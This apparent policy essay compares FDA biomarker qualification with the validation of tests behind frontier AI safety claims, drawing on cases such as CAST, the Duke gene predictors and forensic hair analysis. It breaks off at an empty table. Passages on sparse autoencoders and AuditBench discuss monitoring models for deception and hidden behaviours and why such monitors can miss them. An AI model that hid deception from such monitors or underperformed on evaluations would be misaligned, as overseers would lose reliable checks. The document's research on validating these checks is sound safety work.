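# Qualifying the tests behind frontier AI safety claims: context of use, validation and staged recognition

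## How the FDA qualifies biomarkers, and how well the process has worked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. Most of what the agency knows about a medicine comes from measurements in clinical trials, so it has to decide whether a given measurement means what the drug company takes it to mean. It usually does this while reviewing a single drug. Since 2007, the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program has also offered a way to decide the question once, in public, for every company that might want to use the measurement. Congress gave the program a legal basis in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added Section 507 to the federal drug law. A laboratory faces much the same question when it bases a safety claim about an AI model (a statement that the model does not pose a named risk above a stated level) on a test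 result.

The FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), its guidance for applicants, defines a biomarker as an objectively measurable characteristic of the body that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. A biomarker may be a molecule in the blood, the appearance of a tissue sample or the size of an organ on a scan. The definition excludes measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as symptom questionnaires. These are clinical outcome assessments, which have their own qualification programme.

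Biomarkers have several uses. A safety biomarker indicates that a treatment is doing harm. For example, doctors measure the enzyme alanine aminotransferase (ALT) in the blood because injured liver cells release it. A diagnostic biomarker shows who has a disease. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* gives the example of chloride in sweat for cystic fibrosis. A prognostic biomarker indicates how a disease is likely to progress, and a response biomarker changes when a drug acts on the body. The most ambitious use is as a surrogate endpoint, which a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters because there is evidence that it predicts that outcome. Cancer trials, for instance, often measure tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for longer survival.

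One measurement can do several of these jobs, but proving that it does one does not prove that it does another. The FDA therefore qualifies a biomarker only for a stated context of use, which sets out what the biomarker is for, in which patients and in what kind of study. Qualification means the agency has found that, within those limits, the result "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application".

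### The three submissions

The applicant, legally called a requestor, is often a consortium rather than a single company. It makes three submissions, and the FDA must accept each one before the requestor can make the next.

The requestor first submits a short letter of intent describing the biomarker, how it is measured, the gap in drug development it would fill, and one proposed context of use. The FDA's current outline, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026), allows 500 characters for the context of use and recommends a sentence pattern that gives the biomarker's category, its purpose, the target population and the type of study. The requestor also includes a decision tree, with any cut-off values, showing what would follow from a high or low reading. The FDA accepts or declines the letter based on scientific merit, need, feasibility, and whether the requestor has the information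 and resources to finish. Acceptance lets the project proceed but does not indicate whether the biomarker works.

The requestor and the FDA use the qualification plan to discuss the evidence before the requestor has collected all of it. The requestor describes the existing data, identifies the gaps and proposes studies to fill them, with full protocols and statistical plans where these matter. The FDA again accepts or declines the submission, and its letter lists what it will expect in the final one.

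The full qualification package contains study reports, analysis plans, the code for the main statistical analyses and, unless the agency has agreed to accept summaries, data on individual subjects. The FDA can qualify the biomarker for the requested context of use, qualify it for a different one, or find it not qualified.

The FDA makes much of this process public. For both the letter and the plan, it posts the requestor's name, the proposed context of use, the central content of the submission and its decision letter, even when it declines the project. After a final decision, it adds its reviews with confidential passages removed. It keeps withdrawn projects on the site.

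FDA staff first check that a submission is complete, a step with no deadline. Subject experts then review it and send a recommendation to a committee of scientists and senior medical officers, which makes the decision. The FDA aims to finish this review in 3 months for a letter, 6 for a plan and 10 for a package, counting from the day it declares the submission reviewable. These targets are not legally binding. The agency expressly left evidentiary standards and performance criteria out of its guidance, so requestors learn how much evidence is enough mainly by reading the agency's letters to them and to others.

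### One biomarker from first wording to decision

The letters on glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), another liver enzyme, illustrate this. ALT is an imperfect warning sign of liver injury because damaged muscle releases it too. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy has high ALT before he takes any trial drug, which could mask a liver injury. The FDA explained in a bulletin that GLDH comes mostly from the liver and does not rise with muscle damage. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that runs research consortia and receives 56% of its funding from the FDA and its parent department, requested the qualification of GLDH.

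C-Path first proposed GLDH for monitoring liver-cell injury in healthy subjects and patients, alongside the standard liver tests, in all stages of drug trials. The FDA replied in its *Transition Summary Response Letter* (2018) that the planned studies could not support a claim that broad. C-Path had cut its planned enrolment of people with liver disease from 400 to 200, and those 200 had to cover cancer, congestion, drug overdose and several other conditions, in adults and children, with and without cirrhosis. All the clinical studies were running at one university.

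The FDA also objected to C-Path's target for sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test flags. C-Path wanted to use a normal GLDH reading to rule out liver injury. It had aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 85% or above. The FDA suggested 90% or above for that lower end, because a test used to rule out injury should miss very few cases. With 200 injured patients, the test would have to flag roughly 180 to meet the first target and about 189 to meet the second.

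By the time of its qualification plan, C-Path had narrowed the population to people whose liver enzymes were high because of muscle injury, but it now proposed using GLDH "in place of" ALT. The FDA accepted the plan in May 2020, almost exactly six months after declaring it reviewable, but rewrote the claim. Its *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020) put ALT back among the tests to run alongside GLDH and excluded people with existing liver disease. One reason for its caution was that 6 of 18 patients with cirrhosis who met the usual criteria for liver injury showed no rise in GLDH. The FDA also told C-Path to revise its statement that a normal GLDH reading rules out drug injury.

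The same letter also examines the laboratory assay's analytical validation, the evidence that a tool measures its target accurately and repeatably. Repeated runs varied by less than 5% at 53 units per litre, close to one of the levels that would signal liver injury. They varied by 13% at 7 units, which is within the healthy range, and by nearly 38% at 2 units, the limit of detection. C-Path's own criterion was 10%. The FDA still accepted the assay because it was precise near the level where a doctor would act on it, and because the scatter at 7 units was no more than 2 units either way. The agency was stricter about interference. C-Path had tested whether fat in the blood distorts the reading, but only in samples with far more GLDH than the decision levels, so the FDA asked for data near those levels. In both cases the reviewers focused on error where it could change a decision. This is the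 idea behind fit-for-purpose validation, in which the amount and kind of proof should match the decision that a tool will support.

C-Path's full package reached the FDA on 2 December 2023, and the agency issued its decision more than 23 months later, on 12 November 2025. Under the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), companies may use GLDH alongside the standard tests, including ALT, when drug-induced liver injury is under consideration in trial participants whose enzymes are high because of muscle injury or degeneration. According to the determination's last sentence, nobody has studied GLDH in patients with existing liver disease. C-Path (2025) reported that the effort took more than ten years from first study to qualification. GLDH was first meant as a monitor for everyone but was qualified only as an additional test for one group of patients. The FDA now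 prints the sentence defining that use in its outline for new requestors, as an example of good wording.

### What qualified status gives

The main benefit of qualification is that any company may now use GLDH in this way in any drug programme, even if it took no part in the research, and should not have to prove the biomarker again. This applies until the FDA modifies or withdraws the qualification.

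Qualification covers the biomarker but does not endorse a particular assay. A company may measure GLDH by another method if it shows the reviewers that the method performs about as well as the one used to support the qualification. A manufacturer that wants to sell a GLDH test must still meet the separate rules for medical devices. Qualification is also voluntary. The FDA's page on the *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* confirms that companies can use unqualified tools, which the reviewers of each drug then judge case by case.

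There is also some doubt about whether the FDA's review divisions will rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. A working group that included drug companies, C-Path and former applicants reported this uncertainty in *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026). The group was convened by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation in Washington. It did not count the cases in which a division had asked for more evidence, so the report records the group's doubts but does not show how often this happens. Still, a company that expects such requests has little reason to pay for qualification.

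### Eight qualifications, then three more

The most careful count of the programme's output comes from the same organisation. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) records how far each biomarker project in the FDA's public database had got by 1 July 2025 and, where the database gave dates, how long each step took. The FDA had accepted 61 of the 99 projects listed, and 30 of those 61 had not moved beyond the letter of intent. Eight biomarkers had qualified, seven before the Cures Act became law and the last in 2018, all through the older, informal process. The statutory process had therefore not qualified any biomarkers in more than eight years, and no surrogate endpoint had qualified through either process.

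Reviews of letters took a median of 6 months, against a target of 3. The median rose from 5.1 months for letters submitted before the November 2020 guidance to 13.4 months for the 12 submitted after it. Reviews of plans took a median of 14 months, which is eight months over the 6-month target in the guidance, although Collins and colleagues describe it as seven months over.

The longest stage fell between the FDA's two reviews. After the agency accepted their letter, requestors took a median of 32 months to write a qualification plan, or 47 months if the biomarker was a surrogate endpoint. These medians are rough because they come from 16 and 4 projects. Adding the 32 months to the median times for the two reviews gives more than four years before a typical project reaches its final submission, and requestors spend well over half of that working on their evidence and plan. Faster reviews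 would not shorten that part much, but clearer advice on how much evidence is enough might.

Some of the apparent delay comes from how it was measured. Collins and colleagues counted from the date of submission, whereas the FDA counts from the end of its completeness check. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) found that this check took an average of 27 days for letters and 76 days for plans in the sister programme for clinical outcome assessments. If the check takes about as long for biomarkers, it explains a third or less of the overrun.

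| Submission | FDA target (months) | Biomarkers: median in Collins and colleagues, from submission | Outcome assessments: average in Yang and colleagues, from the end of the completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Qualification plan | 6 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Full package | 10 | no dates in the database | 12.5 |

Soon after the paper appeared, the FDA qualified three biomarkers in under six weeks. It qualified GLDH on 12 November 2025 and announced an AI tool for reading liver biopsies on 8 December. On 19 December it qualified hip bone density, measured by X-ray, as a surrogate endpoint in trials of osteoporosis drugs. According to the FDA (2025), a company can now report the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months instead of waiting for enough patients to break bones. Trials that count fractures can take two to five years.

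The bone-density decision shows how much data and time outcome validation can require. Outcome validation is evidence that a tool's result tracks the thing the decision is about, and for biomarkers the FDA calls it clinical validation. The project's leader, Dennis Black of the University of California, San Francisco, told the university that the team had pooled 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, from about 15 companies. The companies had already been running those trials to get drugs approved. Even with these data available, the project took 12 years from its start to qualification, according to *Proxy Praxis*, an article from the Washington think tank IFP.

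The number of qualified biomarkers did not grow in the first seven months of 2026. The FDA (2026) counted 11 on 1 January, with another 63 in development, 53 of them still at the letter stage. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026), which draws on the agency's September update, reports that the number was still 11 on 31 July. Across all types of tool, 160 projects were in development and 22 tools had been qualified. A separate track for unusual technologies, including AI tools and laboratory-grown organ models, had 27 projects and had produced no qualifications since its launch in 2020.

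### How often drug reviews use a qualified tool

Even a few qualified tools could be very useful if companies used them often. Yang and colleagues at the drug company Genentech checked how often this happened with clinical outcome assessments by searching the FDA's published approval documents for each qualified instrument. By October 2024, the agency had qualified 7 of 86 listed assessments, taking an average of six years for each. Three of the seven appeared in the reviews of 11 medicines. None had served as a primary endpoint, the main result used to judge whether a trial succeeded, and only one appeared in drug labels.

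Even this overstates the effect of qualification. The most used instrument, a questionnaire for heart-failure patients called the KCCQ, accounts for 8 of the 11 medicines. By the paper's chronology, half of those uses came before it qualified in April 2020. Drug reviewers had been accepting it in one form or another since 2003. In lung disease, a qualified symptom diary supported three medicines, but the instrument on all three labels was an older questionnaire that had never been through qualification.

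The search covered only approved drugs, so it missed any qualified tools used in trials that failed or are still running. The FDA had also granted fairly little, since in all seven decision letters it qualified the instrument for exploratory use and stated that further development was needed. Five years after the lung diary qualified, one company asked to use it as a secondary endpoint, and the FDA answered that an exploratory role was more appropriate. The answer was consistent with the decision letter, but a company reading that answer would learn that qualification had brought little benefit.

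### The product-specific route and the European procedure

Most new biomarkers never enter the qualification programme. Instead, a company proposes the measurement in its own trial plan, argues for it with the division that will review the drug, and includes the supporting data in its submission. Friends of Cancer Research compared this route with qualification. The company's own route can be faster because it follows the drug's timetable, and it lets the company keep its data private. But the company pays for all the evidence, and the acceptance generally covers only that drug, so the next company may have to start again. Sometimes repeated acceptance sets a precedent. For example, the FDA took the accumulated evidence on traces of residual cancer in multiple myeloma to a public meeting of outside advisers.

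An individual company has little reason to pay for a qualification, because its competitors can use the result too. "Sponsors aren't in the business of developing drug development tools," Michael Montalto of the drug company Amgen told a meeting covered in Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. John Stone, who worked on the Cures Act as a congressional aide, recalled that earlier versions of the act had also included a confidential pathway, which industry preferred and the FDA opposed for lack of resources. He said some of the excitement faded once that pathway was dropped.

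The European Medicines Agency keeps part of its qualification process confidential. A developer that is still gathering evidence can ask for qualification advice, which the agency gives privately on the planned studies. One that already has the data can ask for a qualification opinion. The agency's committee on human medicines then judges whether the method is acceptable for a stated use, and publishes a draft for comment before adopting the opinion. If the evidence is promising but insufficient, the agency can issue a public letter of support to encourage others to collect more. Much of the dialogue that the FDA publishes during the process therefore stays private in Europe until there is a result, which makes it easier for developers to take part early but harder for outsiders to learn from projects that fail.

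### AIM-NASH, the first qualified AI tool

Both agencies have qualified the same AI tool. AIM-NASH, made by the company PathAI, reads images of liver biopsies from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease. Trials in this disease depend on pathologists to grade fat, inflammation and scarring, and pathologists disagree about the grades. The software proposes grades on the scale already in use. A pathologist then looks at the whole image, accepts or rejects each score, and remains responsible for the result. According to PathAI (2025), the European agency qualified the tool first, and the American agency followed later that year after a process of about five years.

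According to the FDA (2025), pathologists working with AIM-NASH agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists do. The agency was therefore comparing the tool with current practice. Because the validation tested pathologists using the software, it does not show that the software could grade biopsies alone. It also does not establish that the grades predict what happens to patients. For that, the tool relies on whatever link the existing grading scale has with outcomes, so PathAI did not need a study as large as the bone-density project.

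AIM-NASH fits awkwardly with the principle that the FDA qualifies a biomarker and not an assay, because the qualified item is one company's software. GLDH, by contrast, is an enzyme that exists independently of the test, so any competent laboratory can measure it with its own equipment. Most tests of frontier AI models are closer to AIM-NASH, since the questions, prompts and scoring code largely make up the measurement. A second team therefore has no independent reference for checking that its own version measures the same thing.

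### Money, staff and the reforms of 2026

Montalto, PathAI's chief scientific officer during part of the AIM-NASH process, blamed the delay on long gaps between stages and uncertainty about what the agency would accept as validation. Both complaints stem from how the qualification programme is funded. Drug companies pay user fees that finance the review of their products and come with performance goals, but the programme has no such income. FDA staff told a meeting in December 2025 that projects wait when staff shortages make experts from the review divisions unavailable.

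The next user-fee agreement, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, may help a little. The FDA released its proposed commitments on 13 August 2026 (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency would integrate lessons from biomarker qualification into routine drug review. That would address the complaint about review divisions more directly than the shortage of reviewers. Friends of Cancer Research wants published timelines, dedicated funding and easier extension of a context of use, and in the longer term a law that would let recognition grow in tiers. The FDA revised its outline for letters of intent in February 2026. In May it announced an "incubator" that will pool biomarker data from many sources, starting with drug-induced kidney injury, so that its staff can examine biomarkers that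 no requestor has put forward. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for many years, expects outside groups to take the lead for the next few years because the agency has lost so many staff.

Tala Fakhouri, formerly the drug centre's associate director for data science and AI, thinks the FDA keeps conflating analytical with clinical validation. She would have the programme qualify just the measurement method, once for all companies, and leave each company to show that the result matters in the disease it studies, which she calls "a much smaller step than doing everything from scratch every single time". Whether that step would be small depends on the biomarker. GLDH had a good enough assay by 2020, but it took five more years to settle what a reading meant in a patient.

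## Tools that were relied on before they were ready

The decision on GLDH took years. One reason for such caution is that doctors, courts and AI researchers have trusted other tools before the evidence justified it. These cases are well known because the tools failed, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. For that we would need a list of all the tools that people adopted early, many of which presumably worked. The cases do show what kind of evidence was missing and how long people took to notice.

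### Heartbeat suppression as a stand-in for survival

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats in the lower chambers of the heart afterwards, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors inferred that the drugs would also prevent deaths. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, recounts that doctors dispensed hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. Many of them thought a trial would be unethical because they considered it obvious that the drugs worked.

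The FDA had accepted a version of the same inference. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the story from the philosopher Bennett Holman's work. The FDA and the drug companies organised a conference to decide whether approval trials had to count deaths or could count extra heartbeats instead. The cardiologist who led the expert panel set the agenda with company support and, on Holman's account, prevented critical discussion. The FDA agreed to count extra heartbeats, although several of its own people acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a therapeutic effect. Leefmann adopts this account for the sake of argument and does not test it, so the claims about motives rest on Holman alone.

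Two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, came to market in 1986 and 1987. The FDA had labelled them for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause rhythm disturbances. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers.

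The sceptics got their trial in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which first gave heart-attack survivors a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did in 75% of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison, if extra beats were the right thing to measure.

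After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

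The causes of death show how little doctors had learned from the extra beats. According to the abstract of the final analysis in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 43 patients on the drugs died of rhythm disturbances, against 16 on placebo. Another 17 died of other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, against 5 on placebo. Counting extra beats would not have picked up the harm behind these other deaths. Non-lethal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had no warning either. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths.

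Earlier evidence had pointed the same way. In a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide, 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* says the investigators attributed the difference to chance and did not publish the results until 1993. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 systematic review, done while those results were still unpublished, that found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths.

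The death toll is still disputed. The writer Thomas Moore claimed that it exceeded American combat losses in Korea or Vietnam. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for those deaths in national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no temporary increase as sales of the drugs rose and fell. They could rule out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year, but not a smaller one. If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk seen in the trial, it would have killed about 9,000 of them in ten months. Many were taking the drugs for other conditions, so the true number was probably much lower.

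Evidence against a tool also has a context of use. CAST studied only people who had recently had a heart attack, but some doctors have since applied its warning to many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, calls this a major error of interpretation.

### The Duke gene-expression predictors

The measurement in CAST was accurate but did not predict what mattered, whereas at Duke University in North Carolina the measurement itself was wrong. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. They picked the cell lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug from a public panel of 60 tumour cell lines, then found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A model built on those genes could then classify a patient's tumour. A follow-up paper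 suggested that choosing drugs this way might raise the response rate among breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

Duke opened three trials in which the tests chose patients' drugs. They enrolled 127 people with breast or lung cancer.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, examined the method because their colleagues wanted to use it, but they could not reproduce it. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reconstructed what had happened from the posted data. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team had reported a test set of 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones. The dataset they named as its source contained 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones, almost the reverse. If someone had swapped the labels, doctors following a test that appeared accurate would give doxorubicin to the patients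 least likely to benefit. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

The tests had other gaps that were visible without the raw data. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the report of a committee convened after the affair, found that the Duke team had not locked down its models before evaluating them. Locking down means fixing every step, including the cut-off between "sensitive" and "resistant", so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the answers. The team had checked its cisplatin test on ovarian cancer and then used it on patients with lung cancer. It had checked its pemetrexed test only on cells in a dish. In March 2008 Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients. By then, a Duke trial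 that used the test to select treatment had been open for five months.

Duke had a chance to stop the trials in the autumn of 2009, when the National Cancer Institute raised concerns. The university suspended them and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly found that all the samples in a newly posted validation set were mislabelled, and sent Duke a report. University leaders withheld it from the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers complained that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work. They also accepted a false assurance that no trial was using the pemetrexed test. They still concluded that the predictors were "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

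A return to the original records finally ended the trials. The National Cancer Institute asked for the raw data, and in July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to its director about the trials. William Barry, a Duke statistician, then found that the source measurements for the cisplatin test differed from those the Duke investigators had supplied. The test appeared to work with the supplied measurements, but the association disappeared with the true ones.

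Some of this was misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered datasets to make the predictors look better. In one manuscript, he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 subjects. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) counted more than ten retracted papers and several settled lawsuits. The harm to patients is harder to judge. The tests were used to choose among standard treatments, so every patient received an accepted therapy, but some may have received the one less likely to help them.

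The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that developers should lock a test before validating it, use fresh samples, share data and code, and keep the people who run the test from knowing the outcomes. These lessons apply to honest mistakes as well as fraud. Some developers were already working this way. For Oncotype DX, a gene test for breast cancer, the company did the laboratory work and a separate research group compared the scores with patients' outcomes. The Institute of Medicine recorded that an early validation study of a rival test, MammaPrint, reused 78% of the samples that had gone into building it. A later independent study suggested that this reuse had made the results look better than they should have.

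The committee thought an FDA review would probably have caught some of the problems, because the agency would have asked for validation data and a locked procedure. That seems right for the changing cut-offs and the missing lung samples. It is less certain for the falsified numbers, because a reviewer who receives altered data from the applicant can check the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A reviewer of AI developers' own evaluation results would have the same problem, unless the reviewer could see the original transcripts or rerun the test.

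### Hair and bite marks in court

Forensic examiners relied on some of their methods for much longer, with less evidence. For decades, specialists at the FBI laboratory compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope and testified about the resemblance. Some stated or implied that a hair could only have come from one particular person, and others put a statistical weight on the match. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains that hairs are not distinctive enough to identify one person without DNA testing. Giving the match a statistical weight required knowing how often hairs from different people look alike under the microscope, and the ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* reported that research had not established this.

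The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases only after three men prosecuted with hair evidence were exonerated, according to Global News' *FBI, Justice Department pledge review after flawed hair analysis*. By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed 268 trials in which its examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution, and had found erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases involving hair analysis, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made erroneous statements.

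The cases included 32 defendants sentenced to death, 14 of whom had been executed or had died in prison, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FBI admits to flawed forensic testimony*. Other evidence may have supported those convictions. The 96% figure is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence, not the share in which the hair came from somebody else. The method's error rate was still unknown after the review.

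Bite-mark comparison was in a worse state. It assumes that each person's teeth are unique and that skin records them accurately, but nobody has proved either assumption. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, found that examiners "cannot consistently agree on whether an injury is a human bitemark" (quoted in The Intercept, *White House report concludes that bite mark analysis is junk science*, 2016). Without that agreement, there is little point in trying to identify the biter.

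In an addendum, PCAST (2017) restated the council's wider question of when courts should admit expert testimony based on comparisons of this kind. The council answered that a method needs both foundational validity and validity as applied. It has foundational validity if research has shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and validity as applied if the examiner used it reliably in the case before the court. DNA analysis of a single person's sample can have foundational validity but lack validity as applied, for instance if a technician mixes up two tubes.

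Qualification deals mainly with foundational validity, which is whether a method works when a competent team runs it as described. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether a model can help someone do serious harm. Even if a body qualified such an evaluation, someone would still have to check that a particular laboratory ran it as described, on the right version of the model and with enough effort to draw out the model's full ability. The FDA similarly distinguishes a biomarker from the assay each company uses to measure it.

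In a 2009 report, the National Academy of Sciences warned the courts that "little rigorous systematic research" had validated the basic premises of many forensic disciplines, according to Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence*. Seven years later PCAST proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, report every year on which methods had foundational validity. According to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds*, the council wanted these reports to inform courts, not to make NIST a regulator. A scheme for AI tests could also start with advisory reports, though the forensic record suggests that people can ignore such advice for a long time.

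### Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and a text detector

The cases from AI have done less visible harm, partly because researchers found most of the faults themselves. Saliency maps, an early example, colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers used them to argue that a classifier was using the right part of the image, such as a bird and not the branch behind it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image and could not have explained what the model had learned. Maps from other methods, such as plain gradients, did change.

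Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, which is a minimal requirement. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of the 2018 results came from the choice of images and tasks rather than from defects in the methods. Even a good test therefore needs validation, although the basic principle that an explanation should change when the model does has held up well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older complaint that heatmaps often serve as aids to intuition without making a falsifiable claim.

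Sparse autoencoders raised larger hopes. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable idea. Early results in 2023 were encouraging. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. If there were also a feature for deception, a developer might be able to monitor it.

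In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported testing autoencoder features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. When the requests differed from the training examples, classifiers built on the features did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the raw activations. The team then gave autoencoder research lower priority.

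Lee and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. The features an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. In one experiment, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Turning a feature up or down can also work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which does.

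Later in 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that autoencoders are weak at acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind but good at finding ones nobody thought to look for. On this view, early enthusiasts were wrong to treat success at one job as evidence about the other. AuditBench, a set of models with implanted hidden behaviours, has since allowed a direct comparison between autoencoders and other tools. An auditor could reasonably use a feature as a lead to follow up. But anyone claiming that a model is not deceiving people because a deception feature stayed inactive would need to show that the feature activates whenever the model deceives, in every setting the claim covers.

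OpenAI released a detector of AI-written text in January 2023, when teachers were worried about students using ChatGPT, and published the detector's weaknesses the same day. In OpenAI's own tests, it flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI warned people not to use it as their main basis for a decision, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Those two numbers were enough to rule out using the detector to catch students who submitted chatbot essays, which was teachers' main worry. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays came from a chatbot. The detector would flag 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About three in four accusations would be false, and 74 chatbot essays would go undetected. OpenAI had measured the tool honestly but had not named a decision for which these error rates were acceptable. It has since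 worked on watermarks, hidden patterns added to ChatGPT's text as it is written, which a detector could then look for.

### HIV viral load, and the cost of waiting

These cases alone might lead a regulator to reject every indirect measure, and AIDS researchers were tempted to do so soon after CAST. Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs* reported that the statistician Thomas Fleming used CAST as a warning at an Institute of Medicine meeting on markers for AIDS drugs. He said a drug could improve the count of T4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and still do overall harm by some other route. His worry about cell counts was reasonable. In the Concorde trial, which reported in the early 1990s, early treatment with zidovudine raised the counts without improving survival over three years.

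The amount of HIV in the blood turned out to be a much better guide. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) calls a falling viral load a reliable predictor of slower disease and a lower risk of AIDS. It contrasts this with "good" cholesterol, which drugs can raise without reliably preventing heart attacks. Viral load works better partly because HIV causes the disease, so a drug that removes the virus acts on the cause. Extra heartbeats may only have been a sign of a damaged heart. But the heart doctors also had a plausible mechanism, and because plausibility is such a poor guide, there are formal tests of whether a surrogate captures a treatment's effect.

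The FDA approved the first protease inhibitor, saquinavir, in December 1995 based on changes in laboratory markers, including viral load. About 50,000 people with AIDS died in the United States in 1995, and a little over 20,000 in 1997, when combinations containing these drugs were in wide use. If regulators had delayed the whole class by a year, the additional deaths could have approached the difference, nearly 30,000. This is an upper limit because other drugs and better care also contributed to the fall, and because requiring evidence of survival might have delayed approval by less than a year, since trials in very ill patients could show a survival benefit within months.

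The FDA's accelerated approval route allows for this uncertainty. Ayupova and colleagues describe how the agency can accept a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" while the company continues to collect evidence about the outcome itself. For AI, the balance between early use and delay will depend on what the tool is for. Relying on a test too early is the more harmful mistake if the test is flawed and wrongly clears a dangerous model. But holding back a useful monitoring tool until its validation is finished may do more harm than using it early, provided that developers keep their other safeguards when they adopt it.

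The checks that would have exposed the failures differ widely in the effort they require. CAST needed more than 2,000 patients, while the Institute of Medicine committee judged that a proper review of the Duke tests would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. The other entries under effort are rough estimates.

| Tool | What was missing | Check that would have caught the fault | Effort |
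|---|---|---|---|
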